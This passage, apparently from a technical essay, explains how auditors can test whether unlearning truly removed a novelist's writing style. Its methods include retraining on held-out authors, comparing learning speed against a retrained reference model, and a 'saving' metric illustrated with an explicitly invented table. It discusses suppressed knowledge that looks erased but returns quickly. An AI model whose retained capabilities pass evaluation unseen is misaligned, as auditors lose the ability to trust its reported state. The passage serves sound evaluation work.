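An author's novels have much in common stylistically, so they aren't independent of each other in the way that the years of separate events are. If an auditor trains an unlearned model on one of a novelist's books and the model then writes like her other books, it may have recovered her style or learned it from that one book. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit for capabilities in general, and say, for example, that it would be hard to divide the ability to write code into independent halves. Feng and colleagues object more broadly that fine-tuning tests can add information to the model, and say that an evaluation should add as little as possible.

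Splitting by author instead of by book would avoid the problem in some cases, but it requires more than one erased author. If a developer had erased 20 novelists with the same procedure, the auditor could retrain the model on ten and test it on the other ten. Retraining might remove a general tendency to avoid the erased styles without showing the model any prose by the test authors. The two groups should come from different literary schools and preferably different periods, because a model could learn something about one Victorian novelist from another.

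Another option is to train on text about the novelist that isn't in her style, such as a biography or plot summaries by other writers. If the model then writes like her, the text can't have taught it the style directly. The Harry Potter experiment, where facts about the characters brought back the novel's wording, suggests this might work. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that text with a similar sentence structure revives forgotten material best. Text with sentences like the novelist's is therefore most likely to revive the model's ability to imitate her, but it is also most likely to teach that ability anew.

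### Comparing learning speeds

A more general solution is to train the unlearned model and a retrained reference model on the same book. The reference model has never seen the author's work, so its progress shows how fast a model learns the style from the book alone. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it probably retained some knowledge of the style.

Work on image generators shows why this comparison is needed. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) restored erased content with a few pictures of it, although less well when the forgetting had gone deeper. But a generator might also learn something new from a few pictures, so *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned and retrained models the same 20 examples and 50 training steps. Every unlearned model then produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did for handwritten digits, but more for celebrity faces, so only the face result is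 evidence that knowledge survived.

The table below gives invented learning curves for language models. The auditor trains each model on one of the novelist's books, asks it for neutral scenes in her style, and removes any sentence that matches the training book. A verifier then compares the scenes with her other books. The figures show the percentage of scenes it attributes to her.

| Training steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
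|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 61 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 69 |
| Retrained reference | 8 | 14 | 19 | 32 | 47 | 62 |
| Unlearned: suppression | 7 | 32 | 47 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Unlearned: removal | 8 | 14 | 19 | 33 | 48 | 62 |
| Unlearned: general damage | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 29 |

Before retraining, a model with a suppressed style looks like one that has lost the style. After ten steps of retraining, the model with the suppressed style is 18 points ahead of the reference, while the model that lost the style matches the reference.

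After 200 steps, the model that lost the style and the reference model both score 62%, so the book alone explains the result. An auditor without the reference model could easily conclude that all of her style had come back, because 62% is slightly more than the original model scored before any training.

To express the difference as one number, the auditor can choose a target score and count the steps $n$ that each model needs to reach it:

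$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference reaches 47% after 100 steps and the suppressed model reaches it after 20, a saving of 80%. The model that lost the style needs about 97 steps, a saving of 3%. A negative saving means the model learns more slowly than the reference, as happened with DareU, perhaps because unlearning damaged the model.

Damage can also hide surviving knowledge. Suppose that a damaged model needs 90 steps to reach the target. The saving is only 10%, which looks close to removal. The auditor then trains both models on a second author whom neither has seen, and the damaged model needs 300 steps where the reference needs 100. It learns an unfamiliar style three times as slowly as the reference, but learns the novelist's slightly faster. The ratio

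$$\frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}(\text{novelist})/n_{\text{reference}}(\text{novelist})}{n_{\text{unlearned}}(\text{new author})/n_{\text{reference}}(\text{new author})}=\frac{90/100}{300/100}=0.3$$

is well below 1, so the damaged model probably kept a good deal of her style.

Without a reference model retrained without the erased author's text, the auditor could compare how fast the unlearned model learns her style with how fast it learns the styles of several authors who were not in its training data. Those authors should be about as easy to imitate as she is, but this is hard to verify without a model trained on neither their writing nor hers.

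### Access, training budget and proof of absence

Relearning tests require permission to train the model. Auditors can train a model whose weights are published, and Hu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. In that case, a filter could still change what the auditor sees. If a developer offers neither kind of access, auditors can't run the test.

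Relearning tests also take much more work than running a set of prompts. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for each model and measured accuracy after each of six passes through the training data. For style, the auditor must also generate and score new prose at every stage. Testing the unlearned and reference models on two authors, with five runs for each combination and 200 outputs at each of the six points in the table, would produce 24,000 outputs.

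The training budget can determine the result. With too few steps, even a suppressed model may not improve enough to measure, and with too many, every model learns the style from the book. More training can also reduce recovery, as in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, where success fell after 40 steps. The auditor should therefore record the whole curve of scores over training, and choose the target score before testing the unlearned model. Picking the best point on a noisy curve exaggerates recovery, so the auditor must apply the same selection rule to the reference.

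If the style returns quickly in the model but the reference model learns it slowly, that is strong evidence that the model kept it. A slow return is much weaker evidence that the style was removed. If the five runs for each model had a standard deviation of 15 steps, the 95% confidence interval around the 3% saving would run from about −19% to 25%. More runs would narrow the interval, but the result would still apply only to the kind of training the auditor chose. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could store each fact in a separate part of its weights, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't reveal the others. An author's style could likewise survive in a form that a few hundred steps of training on one book wouldn't bring back.
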